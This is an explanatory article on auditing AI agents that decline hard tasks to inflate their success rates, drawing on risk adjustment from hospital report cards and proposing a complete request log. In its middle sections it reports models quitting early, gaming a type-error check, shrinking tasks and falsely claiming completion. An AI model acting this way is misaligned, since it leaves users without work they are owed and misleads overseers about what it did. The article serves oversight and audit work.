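# Auditing AI agents for a preference for easy tasks: risk adjustment with complete interaction logs

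## Why an AI agent's success rate depends on the tasks it takes

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as repairing a software fault or settling a customer's billing complaint. Buyers and supervisors commonly judge an agent by its success rate, the share of attempted tasks that it completes correctly. The rate depends on both the agent's ability and the tasks it attempts, so an agent that can turn work down can raise its success rate by declining harder tasks, even if its ability stays the same.

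Suppose two equally able agents each receive 1,000 requests, 600 easy and 400 hard. Each agent completes 90% of the easy tasks it attempts and 40% of the hard ones. Agent A attempts every task, while Agent B attempts all the easy tasks but only 100 of the hard ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks attempted | 600 | 600 |
| Hard tasks attempted | 400 | 100 |
| Successes | 700 | 580 |
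| Success rate on attempted tasks | 70% | 83% |

Agent B looks better by 13 percentage points, and it has completed 120 fewer tasks.

Health researchers have terms for the difference between the two. An agent's case mix is the mix of tasks it took on, by difficulty and type. Cream-skimming means choosing cases that are likely to turn out well and avoiding the rest. The table shows cream-skimming only because it starts from the request population, which is every task put to the agent in a period, accepted or declined. "Decline" here covers any way of choosing not to complete a request: openly refusing, handing it off to a person, stalling, or giving up early.

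Counting every decline as a failure would lower Agent B's success rate to 58%, which corrects the comparison in this example but can cause problems elsewhere. Some declines are correct (a refund above the agent's authority should go to a person), and penalizing them gives an agent a reason to attempt tasks it should leave alone. Counting declines as failures also doesn't help an agent whose customers happen to send it harder work. Risk adjustment instead compares an agent's results with those expected for cases of the same recorded difficulty. An agent of ordinary ability would succeed on 70% of Agent A's tasks and 83% of Agent B's, so neither agent has an advantage once the comparison allows for case mix. Agent B no longer gains from declining hard work, though somebody still has to review the declined tasks separately.

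### How hospitals and insurers met the problem

In December 1990 New York State began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick each hospital's patients had been. Raw death rates would have made hospitals that operate on the frailest people look worse than hospitals that send them elsewhere. To make the adjustment, hospitals submit a record of each patient's age, heart function and other illnesses. Statisticians pool these records to estimate how likely each patient was to die after the operation. The sum of these probabilities for a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths, and the hospital does well if fewer patients died than expected. Researchers have argued since then about whether surgeons turned away very sick patients despite the adjustment.

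Medicare Advantage uses the same idea to set payments. Medicare is the United States' federal health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage and the government pays them a monthly amount for each member. If that amount were the same for everyone, an insurer would profit by recruiting healthy members. The government therefore scales the payment by a risk score based on facts such as the member's age and recorded diagnoses. The average score is about 1, so an insurer receives roughly 50% more for a member with a score of 1.5 than for an average member. The insurer can then afford to enroll sick people, if the score accurately reflects how sick they are.

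Both arrangements have close counterparts in the market for AI agents, where customers compare agents by success rate and sometimes pay per success. Nobody appears to have published a full audit of this kind for an AI agent. Most of the evidence on how well risk adjustment works when the parties have a stake in the result comes from health care, and applying it to agents is an inference.

### How an agent comes to choose its work

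Operators have good reasons to let agents decline tasks. A customer-service agent that cannot hand a distressed caller to a person is a bad product, and a coding agent that never gives up can use up its budget on a hopeless task. Some systems also let agents pick jobs from a shared queue. Each of these features lets an agent influence its own case mix, even if nobody intended it.

Training can also push an agent toward easy tasks. In reinforcement learning, developers run a model on many tasks, score the results, and adjust the model toward the behavior that scored well. The effect depends on how they score tasks the model declines and hands off. If a success earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and hand-offs are left out of the average, the model can raise its average by declining any task with worse odds than the rest. If a hand-off also earns 0, declining no longer raises the average. If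 developers want to discourage bluffing, they might subtract a point for a failed attempt and leave hand-offs at 0. An attempt with a probability of success *p* is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. This scoring rule is a sensible way to teach an agent to admit its limits, but it also produces the case mix that a cream-skimmer would choose.

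Pricing can also give a vendor reason to avoid hard tasks. Some vendors of customer-service agents charge per resolution, so the client pays only for conversations that the agent settles without human help. The vendor pays for computing whether or not the agent succeeds. If the fee is $1 and an attempt costs 30 cents, a conversation with less than a 30% chance of success loses money on average, and the vendor does better if the agent hands it over at once. Hard conversations also tend to be longer, so they cost more to attempt and need a higher chance of success to break even, although they are less likely to succeed. If attempts cost very little, the vendor has reason to let the agent try almost every conversation, and perhaps to count doubtful cases as resolved.

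### How far case mix moves real success figures

Coding agents' success rates can be compared across types of task because the agents submit much of their work publicly as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a software project's maintainers merge or reject. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Maintainers merged 82.1% of the documentation changes, 66.1% of the new features, and 55.4% of the changes meant to make software run faster. The agents also had different mixes of tasks. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, a larger share than for any other agent, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's.

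At those rates, two hypothetical agents of exactly average skill could have different success rates because of the tasks they take. If four-fifths of an agent's pull requests were documentation and one-fifth were new features, maintainers would merge 78.9% of them, compared with 69.3% if the proportions were reversed. This gap of nearly 10 points is about as large as the actual one between OpenAI Codex (77.9%) and Copilot (68.0%), which most readers would take for a difference in quality.

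In that actual case, a good part of the gap is probably due to quality. On bug fixes alone, Codex did better than Copilot by more than chance would explain, and far better than the agent Devin (83.0% against 45.6%). Devin did better than Codex on test-writing, 64.7% to 59.6%, despite having the lowest overall rate of the five agents, but that difference could be due to chance. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task, only six passed the strict threshold that Pinna and colleagues set, all of them on bug fixes or new features. Case mix can also hide improvement. Devin's acceptance rate rose from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 active weeks, while new features, which maintainers accept less often than documentation, grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of its work.

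*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers the 33,596 pull requests from which that sample came and reports a similar pattern, with 84% merged for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work. Codex supplied 21,799 of those requests, so the pooled rates largely describe one agent. But other agents show the same pattern. Devin's rate fell from 71% on documentation to 35% on performance work, and Copilot's fell from 61% to 27%. Codex also leads on most types of task in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), where it was the only agent above 80% on both new features and bug fixes. Correcting for task type would therefore change some comparisons between coding agents but not others.

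These figures have three limitations. Maintainers may review documentation less strictly, which would explain part of the slope. A merged change can still contain bugs. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests, so their data exclude any task that an agent gave up before submitting anything.

A comparison by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that selection may matter even more when users decide what to ask. It builds on a measure from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR reports a task horizon for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, so neither the model nor a user selects them. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) calculated a similar figure from real use, mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The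 data were a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

| Setting | Task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| METR's fixed tasks | 2 hours |
| API use | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | about 19 hours (extrapolated) |

In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours. On Claude.ai it fell so slowly that Anthropic got the 19-hour figure by extending a fitted straight line.

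Anthropic offers two explanations for the spread. One is that people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to complete, which Anthropic (2026), in a shorter summary of the same findings, calls a form of selection bias. The other is that people in a conversation break a long task into steps and correct course after each reply, so that a nineteen-hour task becomes a series of shorter ones supervised by the user. An auditor would want to separate these explanations, since only the first is a matter of case mix. The API figure is weak evidence for selection. Each API record in the sample is a single prompt and reply (sometimes from the middle of a longer session), which leaves less room for correction, yet the horizon is nearly twice METR's. The evidence is weak because the two figures differ in other ways. For the API figure, Claude itself estimated both whether each task had succeeded and how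 long a person would have needed, and the API traffic covers a broader range of work than METR's software engineering tasks.

Users chose the tasks in this comparison, so it provides no evidence about whether Claude avoided any. But selection distorts a success rate in the same way no matter who does it. Anthropic also notes that this makes progress harder to track, because a better model may not show a longer horizon in such data if users respond by giving it harder tasks.

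Anthropic's later Economic Index report, published in March (Anthropic, 2026), includes something close to a small risk adjustment. It found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. They may have learned to use Claude better, or they may have brought it easier tasks. When Anthropic compared users only within the same narrowly defined task, the difference shrank to about 3 points. Adding controls for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation brought it back to about 4. Task mix therefore explained some, but far from all, of the original difference. The rest could partly reflect another kind of selection, since people who got poor results early on may have stopped using Claude and left the sample.

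### Whether agents themselves avoid hard tasks

Evidence that models avoid tasks comes almost entirely from experiments, and none of it shows an agent cream-skimming in deployment. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test of choice in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small models from the Llama and Mistral families) to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale up to 100. In separate sessions, they presented 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told the models to select one task from each pair and do it. When a model made the same choice both times it saw a pair, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other. The models strongly avoided a task if a prefix told them that it was probably too difficult and that their effort would make no real difference.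 A promised reward of $1,000 made them more likely to select a task.

The ratings that models gave before each task also correlated with the quality of their answers, as judged by a language model, at an average of 0.33 across models. A model that chose tasks by its ratings would therefore tend to take tasks on which it does better than average, even if it were not trying to improve its record.

Still, this differs somewhat from a preference for easy tasks. The ratings rose with interest, value and challenge as well as mastery, so a model could well pass over an easy but dull task. The task set also deliberately included tasks that language models cannot or should not do, such as physical actions and illegal requests, which may account for part of the correlation with quality. The experimenters stopped each session once the model named its choice, so no model carried out the task it picked,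 and nothing in the set-up rewarded a good success rate. The five models are also well behind current ones.

Somewhat newer models showed a related habit in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026). Five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose their own goals in a learning task from cognitive science. People doing the task explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly poorly, and separate instances of the same model varied little. Repeating what works resembles cream-skimming but might have quite different causes. If the habit did carry over to a queue of real work, copies of one agent would tend to choose the same tasks and leave the same ones undone, because they vary so little.

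Giving up on a task already under way is better documented. *Why do models task game?* examines task gaming, in which a model appears to complete a task without doing so. In one test, the model must add a marker file to a small Python code base and write a check that blocks any commit (a saved change) while the code contains type errors, which are places where it mishandles kinds of data. The code base starts with 258 of these errors. DeepSeek v4 Pro left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, typically writing a check that covered only the files in the current change. The same investigation also found evidence against general laziness. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to speed up a program after being told that the work would be thrown away and that they didn't need to do any more.

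A follow-up experiment in 2026 varied the number of errors in an almost unchanged version of the type-error task. It used Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model that does not reason at length before it acts, with 100 runs for each number of errors. The prompt included an explicit instruction to fix any type errors that came up.

| Type errors in the code | Runs that quit without committing | Quitting runs with no edits at all | Median steps before quitting |
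|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The model quit only moderately more often with 258 errors than with 10, but it was far less likely to try anything first. Almost every quitting run included some editing when there were 10 errors, and almost none did when there were 258. The model had run the type checker and had the details of the errors, but it never used the count to estimate the work. The wording of the reward also had a large effect. With 258 errors, the model began a genuine repair in 1 run of 100 when a note said grading was all-or-nothing, and in 41 when the note promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed.

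The runs with 10 errors also show how much a success rate can rise when it excludes abandoned runs. Forty of them ended in a commit, and 15 of those commits were honest. The success rate is therefore 15% over all 100 runs, but 38% over the runs that ended in a commit. A supervisor would not recognize every abandoned run as abandoned. In one run with 258 errors, the model's closing message presented the blocked commit as proof that the new check was working.

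The experiment tested one fairly small model on one kind of task. The experimenters assigned the task, so the model had no easier one to switch to. The result shows that a model can give up early after a visible sign of difficulty, which is one part of cream-skimming. It does not show whether larger models do the same, or whether any agent gives up more often when declining tasks improves its record.

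Evidence from everyday use consists mainly of impressions. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current systems often stop early and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. It says this happens mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, and on work that is hard to check with a program. This is a researcher's observation rather than a measurement, and it concerns tasks the systems had already taken on.

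## Logging every request, including the declined ones

A list of attempted tasks leaves out the ones the agent avoided, so an audit has to start by recording every task before the agent decides what to do with it. In research on New York's report cards for bypass surgery, the findings depended on which patients were counted. Studies that counted only patients who had surgery found that fewer died once reporting began, but a study that also counted patients who might have needed surgery found that reporting did harm.

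### Counting the patients who never had surgery

*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) summarizes an early study in which deaths within 30 days of heart bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients after public reporting began, compared with 19% nationwide. Surgeons may have got better, but the figures would also have improved if they had operated on fewer of the sickest people. A record of operations isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

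To separate them, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, followed two groups of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. One was the usual group, about 970,000 people who had bypass surgery, and the other was about 1.77 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons choose who enters the first group but have almost no influence over who enters the second, because a heart attack is an emergency and the patient nearly always stays at the hospital where they first arrive. For each group, the researchers subtracted the change in other states from the change in New York and Pennsylvania after those two states introduced report cards, which removes any nationwide trend.

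| Estimated effect of report cards | All heart-attack patients | Bypass patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Illness before treatment | No decline | 3.7% to 5.3% lower |
| Death within a year | Up 0.45 points (weak evidence) | Down 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | Up 0.5 points | Up 0.1 to 0.3 points |

The right-hand column reproduces the favorable findings of the earlier studies. Bypass patients died less often, but they had also been healthier before surgery. Among heart-attack patients, the share who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.60 to 0.91 percentage points, on a base of 13.1%, and all of that increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year, had about as many bypass operations as before but fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery from the inside with a balloon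 (down 1.5 to 1.7 points, on a base of 8.8%).

The sicker patients also did worse. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose about 2.3 percentage points more than that of healthier patients, for a net rise of about 2.1 points. For scale, 9.4% of all heart-attack patients returned to hospital with heart failure in 1994. Repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, and hospital spending rose by about 4% for the average patient. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

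They measured illness by how much each patient's hospital care had cost in the previous year, which Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, call idiosyncratic. That criticism applies to the split between sicker and healthier patients, but the half-point rise in heart failure across all heart-attack patients doesn't depend on any measure of severity. A more basic worry is that only two states had report cards of this kind, so anything else that changed in those states could distort the result. The rise in heart failure among sicker patients still appeared when the comparison was limited to three neighboring states, and when it allowed for existing trends.

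Shahian and colleagues, most of them heart surgeons, also collect evidence that New York's surgeons did not avoid risk. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of bypass patients with an expected death rate of at least 7.5% grew by 73%, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients grew by 11.4%. Fewer New Yorkers left the state for surgery. This evidence is serious, but the 73% relies on risk factors that the hospitals themselves recorded, and it leaves out the high-risk patients whom surgeons turned down, since nobody counted them.

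Heart-attack patients don't quite fill that gap either. They make up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, and most bypass operations are planned, which gives surgeons more room to choose their patients. But an auditor needs a group like this one, whose membership doesn't depend on the party under audit.

### Refused patients and New York's exemption for shock

*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack, 1999) surveyed all 150 heart surgeons in New York in 1997, and 104 replied. Of these, 62% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. Yet 70% reported no change in their practice. Both answers could be true if most surgeons refused only one or two patients, and refusals that rare would hardly affect statewide averages.

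Doctors who perform angioplasty give similar answers. *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) describes a survey in which almost 80% of the New York respondents agreed that published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients. In *A Survey of Interventional Cardiologists' Attitudes and Beliefs About Public Reporting* (2018), 65% of respondents said they had avoided the procedure at least twice because a death might hurt their published results, and 59% said colleagues had pressured them to do so. Only 149 of the 456 doctors approached for the 2018 survey took part, and those who resented the system may have been more willing to respond.

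Some studies of angioplasty also start from everyone with the illness. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare heart-attack patients in three states with public reporting to those in seven nearby states without it. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had angioplasty, against 42.7% in the others. For patients in cardiogenic shock (when the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood) or cardiac arrest, the figures were 41.5% and 46.7%. Overall death rates did not differ, so perhaps some of the missing procedures would not have helped.

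In 2006, New York stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock in its published angioplasty results, at first on trial and permanently from 2008. Treating these patients can greatly worsen a doctor's record. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) gives a death rate of about 0.6% for planned angioplasty and over 40% for patients in shock. The change was close to an experiment, because if doctors had been avoiding patients in shock to protect their records, excluding those patients from the results should have raised their treatment rate.

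In the first of two studies that Zimmet discusses, angioplasty for heart-attack patients in shock rose from 30.5% to 39.7% in New York after the exemption, and hospital deaths fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, New York's doctors were 28% more likely to perform the procedure than before, compared with 9% in other states. The second, *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016), matched New York's patients with similar ones in Michigan, which had no public reporting. It found almost the same rise in New York, from 31.1% to 40.7%, but a larger one in Michigan, from 41.2% to 57.8%. On those figures, the exemption may have had little effect, since treatment was becoming more common anyway.

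A later exemption seems to have had no effect. In 2010, New York stopped counting some patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, but *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) found that angioplasty remained about a fifth less likely there than in other states. The evidence is fairly consistent that reporting states treat fewer of the gravest cases, but mixed on whether exempting those cases fixes the problem.

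Exempting a type of case from a score can lead people to classify more cases as that type. Bangalore and colleagues found that doctors in New York began performing more right-heart catheterizations, a test that can help a case qualify for the shock exemption, even as the test became rarer among heart-attack patients generally. An operator who exempts "out of scope" tasks from an agent's score should likewise expect more tasks to get that label. Exempt requests therefore belong in the log, even if they don't count toward the score.

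### The case that reporting improved care

Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, looked at individual New York hospitals instead of whole states. Within a year of the state first naming a hospital as having unusually high bypass mortality, its risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.82%. These hospitals also treated about five fewer bypass patients a month, roughly a tenth of an average hospital's volume. The decline was in low-risk patients, while hospitals avoiding difficult cases would have treated fewer high-risk patients, whose number stayed the same.

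This is good evidence that bad publicity led some hospitals to improve. But some of the fall may be a return to normal after a run of bad luck, since the state singles out hospitals for poor results. The design also compares each hospital with the rest of New York in the same year, so it would not detect every hospital in the state growing more cautious at once.

Campanella and colleagues pooled ten studies from several countries and kinds of care and found death rates 15% lower with public reporting, although the studies varied widely. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that reporting brings modest improvements, along with some avoidance of high-risk cases. Shahian and colleagues consider the evidence of avoidance much stronger for angioplasty than for surgery.

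Publishing an agent's results could both improve its work and encourage it to avoid hard tasks. A log of only the tasks it attempted would show the improvement but miss most of the avoidance.

### What the log should contain

Requests to an AI agent usually arrive as text through software that can record them all, so its operator, unlike a hospital, can log a declined request as easily as a completed one. There appears to be no standard for such a log, so the specification below is inferred from hospitals' experience and the known ways agents give up.

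| Field | What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Text and attachments exactly as received, with a serial number | Rate difficulty from what the agent saw |
| Time | Arrival, first action, last action | Find stalling |
| Model version | Model, instructions and available tools | Spot changes after an update |
| Router decision | Where the routing software sent the request, and under which rule | Find selection before the agent's turn |
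| Offer | Whether the agent could decline, and which other tasks it could see | Separate a free choice from an assignment |
| Decision | Accepted, refused, handed off, or never clearly decided | Calculate acceptance rates |
| Stated reason | The agent's own words, plus a code from a fixed list | Compare reasons with behavior |
| Hand-off | Who received the task, when, and with what information | Follow the task to its end |
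| Abandonment point | Steps taken, changes made and money spent before stopping | Tell a real attempt from a token one |
| Outcome | Result after a fixed waiting period, including for declined tasks | Compare tasks kept with tasks passed on |

The log should have a separate field for the decision made by the router, the software that assigns each request to a model, agent or person. Routing can leave an agent with easier requests. For example, if the router sends long or angry messages straight to human staff, the agent's success rate rises even though the agent never declined anything. The system should therefore assign serial numbers before routing, so that auditors can detect missing requests from gaps in the sequence.

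The offer field matters most where agents pick from a shared queue. An agent that reads twelve job descriptions and takes the shortest has passed over eleven jobs without explicitly declining any of them. The log should therefore record which jobs the agent opened or saw listed, as well as the one it took. Another agent may take a skipped job minutes later, so auditors need to count each agent's choice separately from what happens to the job.

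Operators also have to decide what counts as one request. A user who gets a refusal often rewords the task and tries again. If an agent refuses a hard task three times and then completes it, counting each attempt separately would give four requests, while counting only the last would erase the refusals. Operators can avoid both problems by linking the attempts under one task number and keeping each decision. They face a similar choice when one message contains an easy job and a hard one, and the agent does only the easy one. They should split such a message into its parts before anyone sees which parts the agent completed.

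As far as possible, the surrounding software should fill in these fields instead of the agent. An agent's own account is especially unreliable for abandoned work, as the type-error experiment showed. The stated reason has to come from the agent, so auditors should treat it as a claim to check. A registry of heart-attack patients in shock at 11 New York hospitals shows how to compare stated reasons with the factors that predict a decision. In *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025) read the charts of patients whom doctors had not treated invasively. The most common written reasons were unclear neurological condition (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other medical problems (25%). They then found that older age, poor kidney function, cardiac arrest and more advanced shock predicted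 the decision.

The two lists overlap, since a patient's neurological condition is often unclear after cardiac arrest, but age isn't among the written reasons. An auditor can run the same comparison on an agent. If an agent cites missing permissions for most of its declines, but task length predicts its declines better than permissions do, the stated reason is probably incomplete. This wouldn't prove skimming, because long tasks may need more permissions.

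### How to recognize a decline

Open refusals and hand-offs are easy to find because the agent announces them. Other declines look like ordinary work or a decision by the user.

| Form of decline | Trace in the log | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A refusal and no work | A rule forbids the task |
| Hand-off | A transfer to a person or another agent | The recipient is better at it |
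| Endless clarifying questions | Several questions before any work, then silence from the user | The request was unclear |
| Stalling | Long gaps, or promises without action | An outage, or a wait for approval |
| Early abandonment | A run that ends after a few steps with little or nothing changed | The task proved impossible |
| Shrinking the task | Finished work that covers less than the request | The user agreed to less |
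| Discouraging the user | A withdrawal soon after a warning about cost or difficulty | The warning was accurate |

Clarifying questions are probably the hardest to judge, because a good agent asks them too. Suppose an agent receives 600 easy requests and 400 hard ones. It refuses 6 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones. In another 24 easy cases and 100 hard ones, it asks several questions and the user never replies. If the operator records these unanswered cases as "user left," the agent's acceptance rate is 99% for easy requests and 90% for hard ones, a gap of 9 points. If the operator counts them as declines, the rates are 95% and 65%, a gap of 30 points.

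The true figure probably lies somewhere between those figures, and auditors can use the log to narrow the range. They can check whether the request already contained the answer to the agent's question. Where the user did reply, they can check whether the reply changed what the agent did next. They can also give the same requests to another agent or a person and count the questions asked before work begins. If a competent worker could have started at once on 70 of the 100 hard requests, those 70 count as declines, and the other 30 stay in a separate category.

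The auditor needs to set a threshold for early abandonment in advance. In the type-error experiment, the absence of edits was a clear signal. An auditor might count an unsuccessful run as abandoned early if the agent made no relevant change, and as a failed attempt otherwise. An agent could defeat this rule by making one trivial edit before quitting, so the auditor should also compare the effort spent on failed easy tasks and failed hard ones. An agent that really tries should usually spend more on the hard ones.

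Auditors can easily miss that an agent has shrunk a task, because the log shows a completed job and often a satisfied closing message. They have to compare the finished work with the original request, which is another reason to store the request exactly as it arrived. If the agent summarizes the task before starting, auditors should not compare the work with that summary, since it may already describe the smaller job.

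If the log is large, a language model can first mark likely soft declines. Human reviewers should then read a random sample of both marked and unmarked cases, without knowing which agent handled them. If they read only the marked cases, they won't find the kinds of decline the model misses.

### Which declines are right

An agent should decline some requests, and the easiest of these to confirm are the ones that break a rule, such as requests for help with fraud. The operator writes the rules down before the audit period, and a reviewer applies them to both accepted and declined requests. Reviewing only the declined ones would miss an agent that invokes a rule when the task is hard and ignores it when the task is easy.

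Lack of competence is more difficult to assess, because a low chance of success is both an honest reason to decline and the motive for skimming. Whether the decline is right depends on what happens to the task afterward. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success and *q* the chance of whoever receives the task instead. Let *V* be the value of a success, *L* the harm from a failed attempt by the agent, *c* the cost of an attempt, and *h* the cost of a hand-off. If a failed hand-off does no further harm, the two options are worth on average:

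- Attempt: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*
- Hand-off: *qV* − *h*

An agent might have a 40% chance of completing a task worth $50, where a failed attempt does $10 of harm, trying costs $1 and handing off costs $15. Attempting the task is then worth $13 on average. If a human colleague would succeed 80% of the time, handing it off is worth $25, so the agent should decline. If the colleague is so busy that the task has only a 30% chance of getting done, handing it off is worth nothing, so the agent should try. The right choice differs even though the agent, the task and the stated reason are the same. An agent that can try first and still hand over cleanly afterward has even less reason to decline at the start.

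There is evidence from hospitals that some selection sends cases to better providers. Dranove and colleagues used teaching hospitals as a proxy for high quality. After the report cards, teaching hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania took in sicker heart-attack patients than before, while other hospitals saw no change. Each hospital's heart-attack patients also became more alike, as one would expect if patients or their doctors were choosing hospitals based on severity. Shahian and colleagues describe a study of New York surgeons in which riskier patients tended to have surgeons with better risk-adjusted results, even within the same hospital.

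How this sorting came about is less clear. In *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral*, New York cardiologists in 2011 reported making little use of the cards when choosing a surgeon. Surgeons declining patients or leaving the field may have caused some of the sorting. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that 20% of New York surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped performing bypass surgery after a report card, compared with 5% of the others, although 10 of the 18 who answered a survey question about it denied that the card had influenced them.

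A California study shows what a log of declined requests would add. Shahian and colleagues report that after the state published its results, hospitals with high death rates operated on healthier patients, whose expected mortality was about a quarter lower. The hospitals may have turned sick patients away, or doctors may have begun sending those patients to better hospitals. Surgical records are consistent with both explanations. A log of every referral, including where each refused patient ended up, would have made it fairly easy to tell them apart.

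An auditor needs to follow each task the agent hands off to its destination. If declined tasks reach a person or another agent that completes them at a higher rate than this agent achieves on similar work, the declines look like good referrals. If they go back to the queue and stay there, they look like skimming. If nobody attempts a declined task, the log can't show how it would have gone, so an auditor would need to have a sample of such tasks tried. Better referral also doesn't guarantee better results overall. Dranove and colleagues found that matching improved while outcomes for sicker patients worsened in the same states and years.

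### Requests and outcomes that never reach the log

Even a complete log contains only the requests that users make. Users who have had a few refusals may stop bringing the agent hard tasks, and its record will then improve without any new refusals in the log to explain the change. Something similar may happen in medicine. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 59% of cardiologists found it harder to place severely ill patients for bypass surgery after report cards were introduced. A cardiologist who expects a refusal may not refer the next such patient, who would then be missing even from a complete log of referrals.

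Like Dranove and colleagues, auditors can look for a record of need that exists whether or not anyone consults the agent. For a coding agent, this could be every issue in a project's tracker. For a customer-service agent, it could be every complaint the company receives by phone, email or chat. If hard issues make up 40% of the tracker but only 15% of what people send the agent, users are holding hard work back. They may have good reason to, since people generally give a tool the work it does well. If the share of hard issues among requests dropped soon after refusals rose, that would point more toward deterrence, especially if new users, who haven't yet been refused, still send the agent hard work.

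Filters can also remove requests before logging begins. A chat menu may offer only five topics, a size limit may reject a long document, or a safety filter may block a message before the agent sees it. The remedy is to log each request as it enters the operator's systems and to record each filtering decision and its reason. If another company runs the filter, as when a vendor's agent works behind a client's website, the auditor needs both companies' records.

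Many outcomes take time to appear. New York's bypass reports counted deaths in the hospital, while Dranove and colleagues tracked patients for a year and found harm in the form of later heart failure. A software repair can pass its tests and cause a failure months later, and a customer whose complaint was marked resolved may call again the next week. The auditor should set a waiting period before the audit begins and apply it equally to tasks the agent kept and tasks it passed on. Otherwise the audit will count the agent's quick successes but leave out slower work by the people who took over its hard cases.

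### Privacy and the law on keeping logs

A complete log holds everything users typed, including requests the agent declined. This text may contain medical details, passwords or trade secrets. Operators can reduce the exposure by replacing names and account numbers with codes, using the same code each time so that repeated attempts stay linked. They can also let the auditor run the analysis inside the operator's systems and take away only totals. Or they can have a language model label each request by type, difficulty and form of decline, so that people see only counts for groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Economic Index used Claude in a similar way.

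These protections weaken the audit in some cases. If the operator suppresses any group with fewer than 50 requests, a rare kind of hard task with 30 requests, 28 of them declined, disappears from the results, even though skimming might be worst there. Merging rare types into one "other hard tasks" group keeps them in the count but loses some detail. A few people will also still have to read some requests in full to check model-generated labels against the original text.

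The EU AI Act will require some logs, but not necessarily ones that suit this purpose. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organizations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Ordinary coding and customer-service agents will usually not count as high-risk.

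These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *The National Law Review*. Article 12 lists the purposes of logging as finding risks and monitoring how a system performs. The article doesn't mention declined requests, and an operator could plausibly comply with a log that begins only when the agent starts work.

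Six months may also be too short. If auditors wait three months for outcomes, they have only three months left to rate and analyze the earliest requests before the operator can delete them. Keeping everything longer conflicts with the EU's data protection rules, which bar organizations from holding personal data longer than its purpose requires. One compromise is to delete most of the text once raters have scored it, but keep the codes for every request and the full text of a random sample. The sample should include a larger share of the declined requests than of the accepted ones, since an auditor is most likely to need to reread the declined ones.

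## Rating how hard each task was before the agent decided

Once the log holds every request, the auditor can sort the requests into difficulty bands, which are groups with similar expected success. A rating may use only what existed before the agent decided whether to take the task, such as the request, its attachments and the state of the code or customer account at that moment. Tokens used (the units of text that a model reads and writes), steps taken and errors met are part of the agent's later performance, so adjusting for them hides failure. New York's risk adjustment for bypass surgery uses facts known before the operation, such as age and heart function. If it also counted bleeding during the operation as a risk factor, surgeons who caused more bleeding would appear to have sicker patients.

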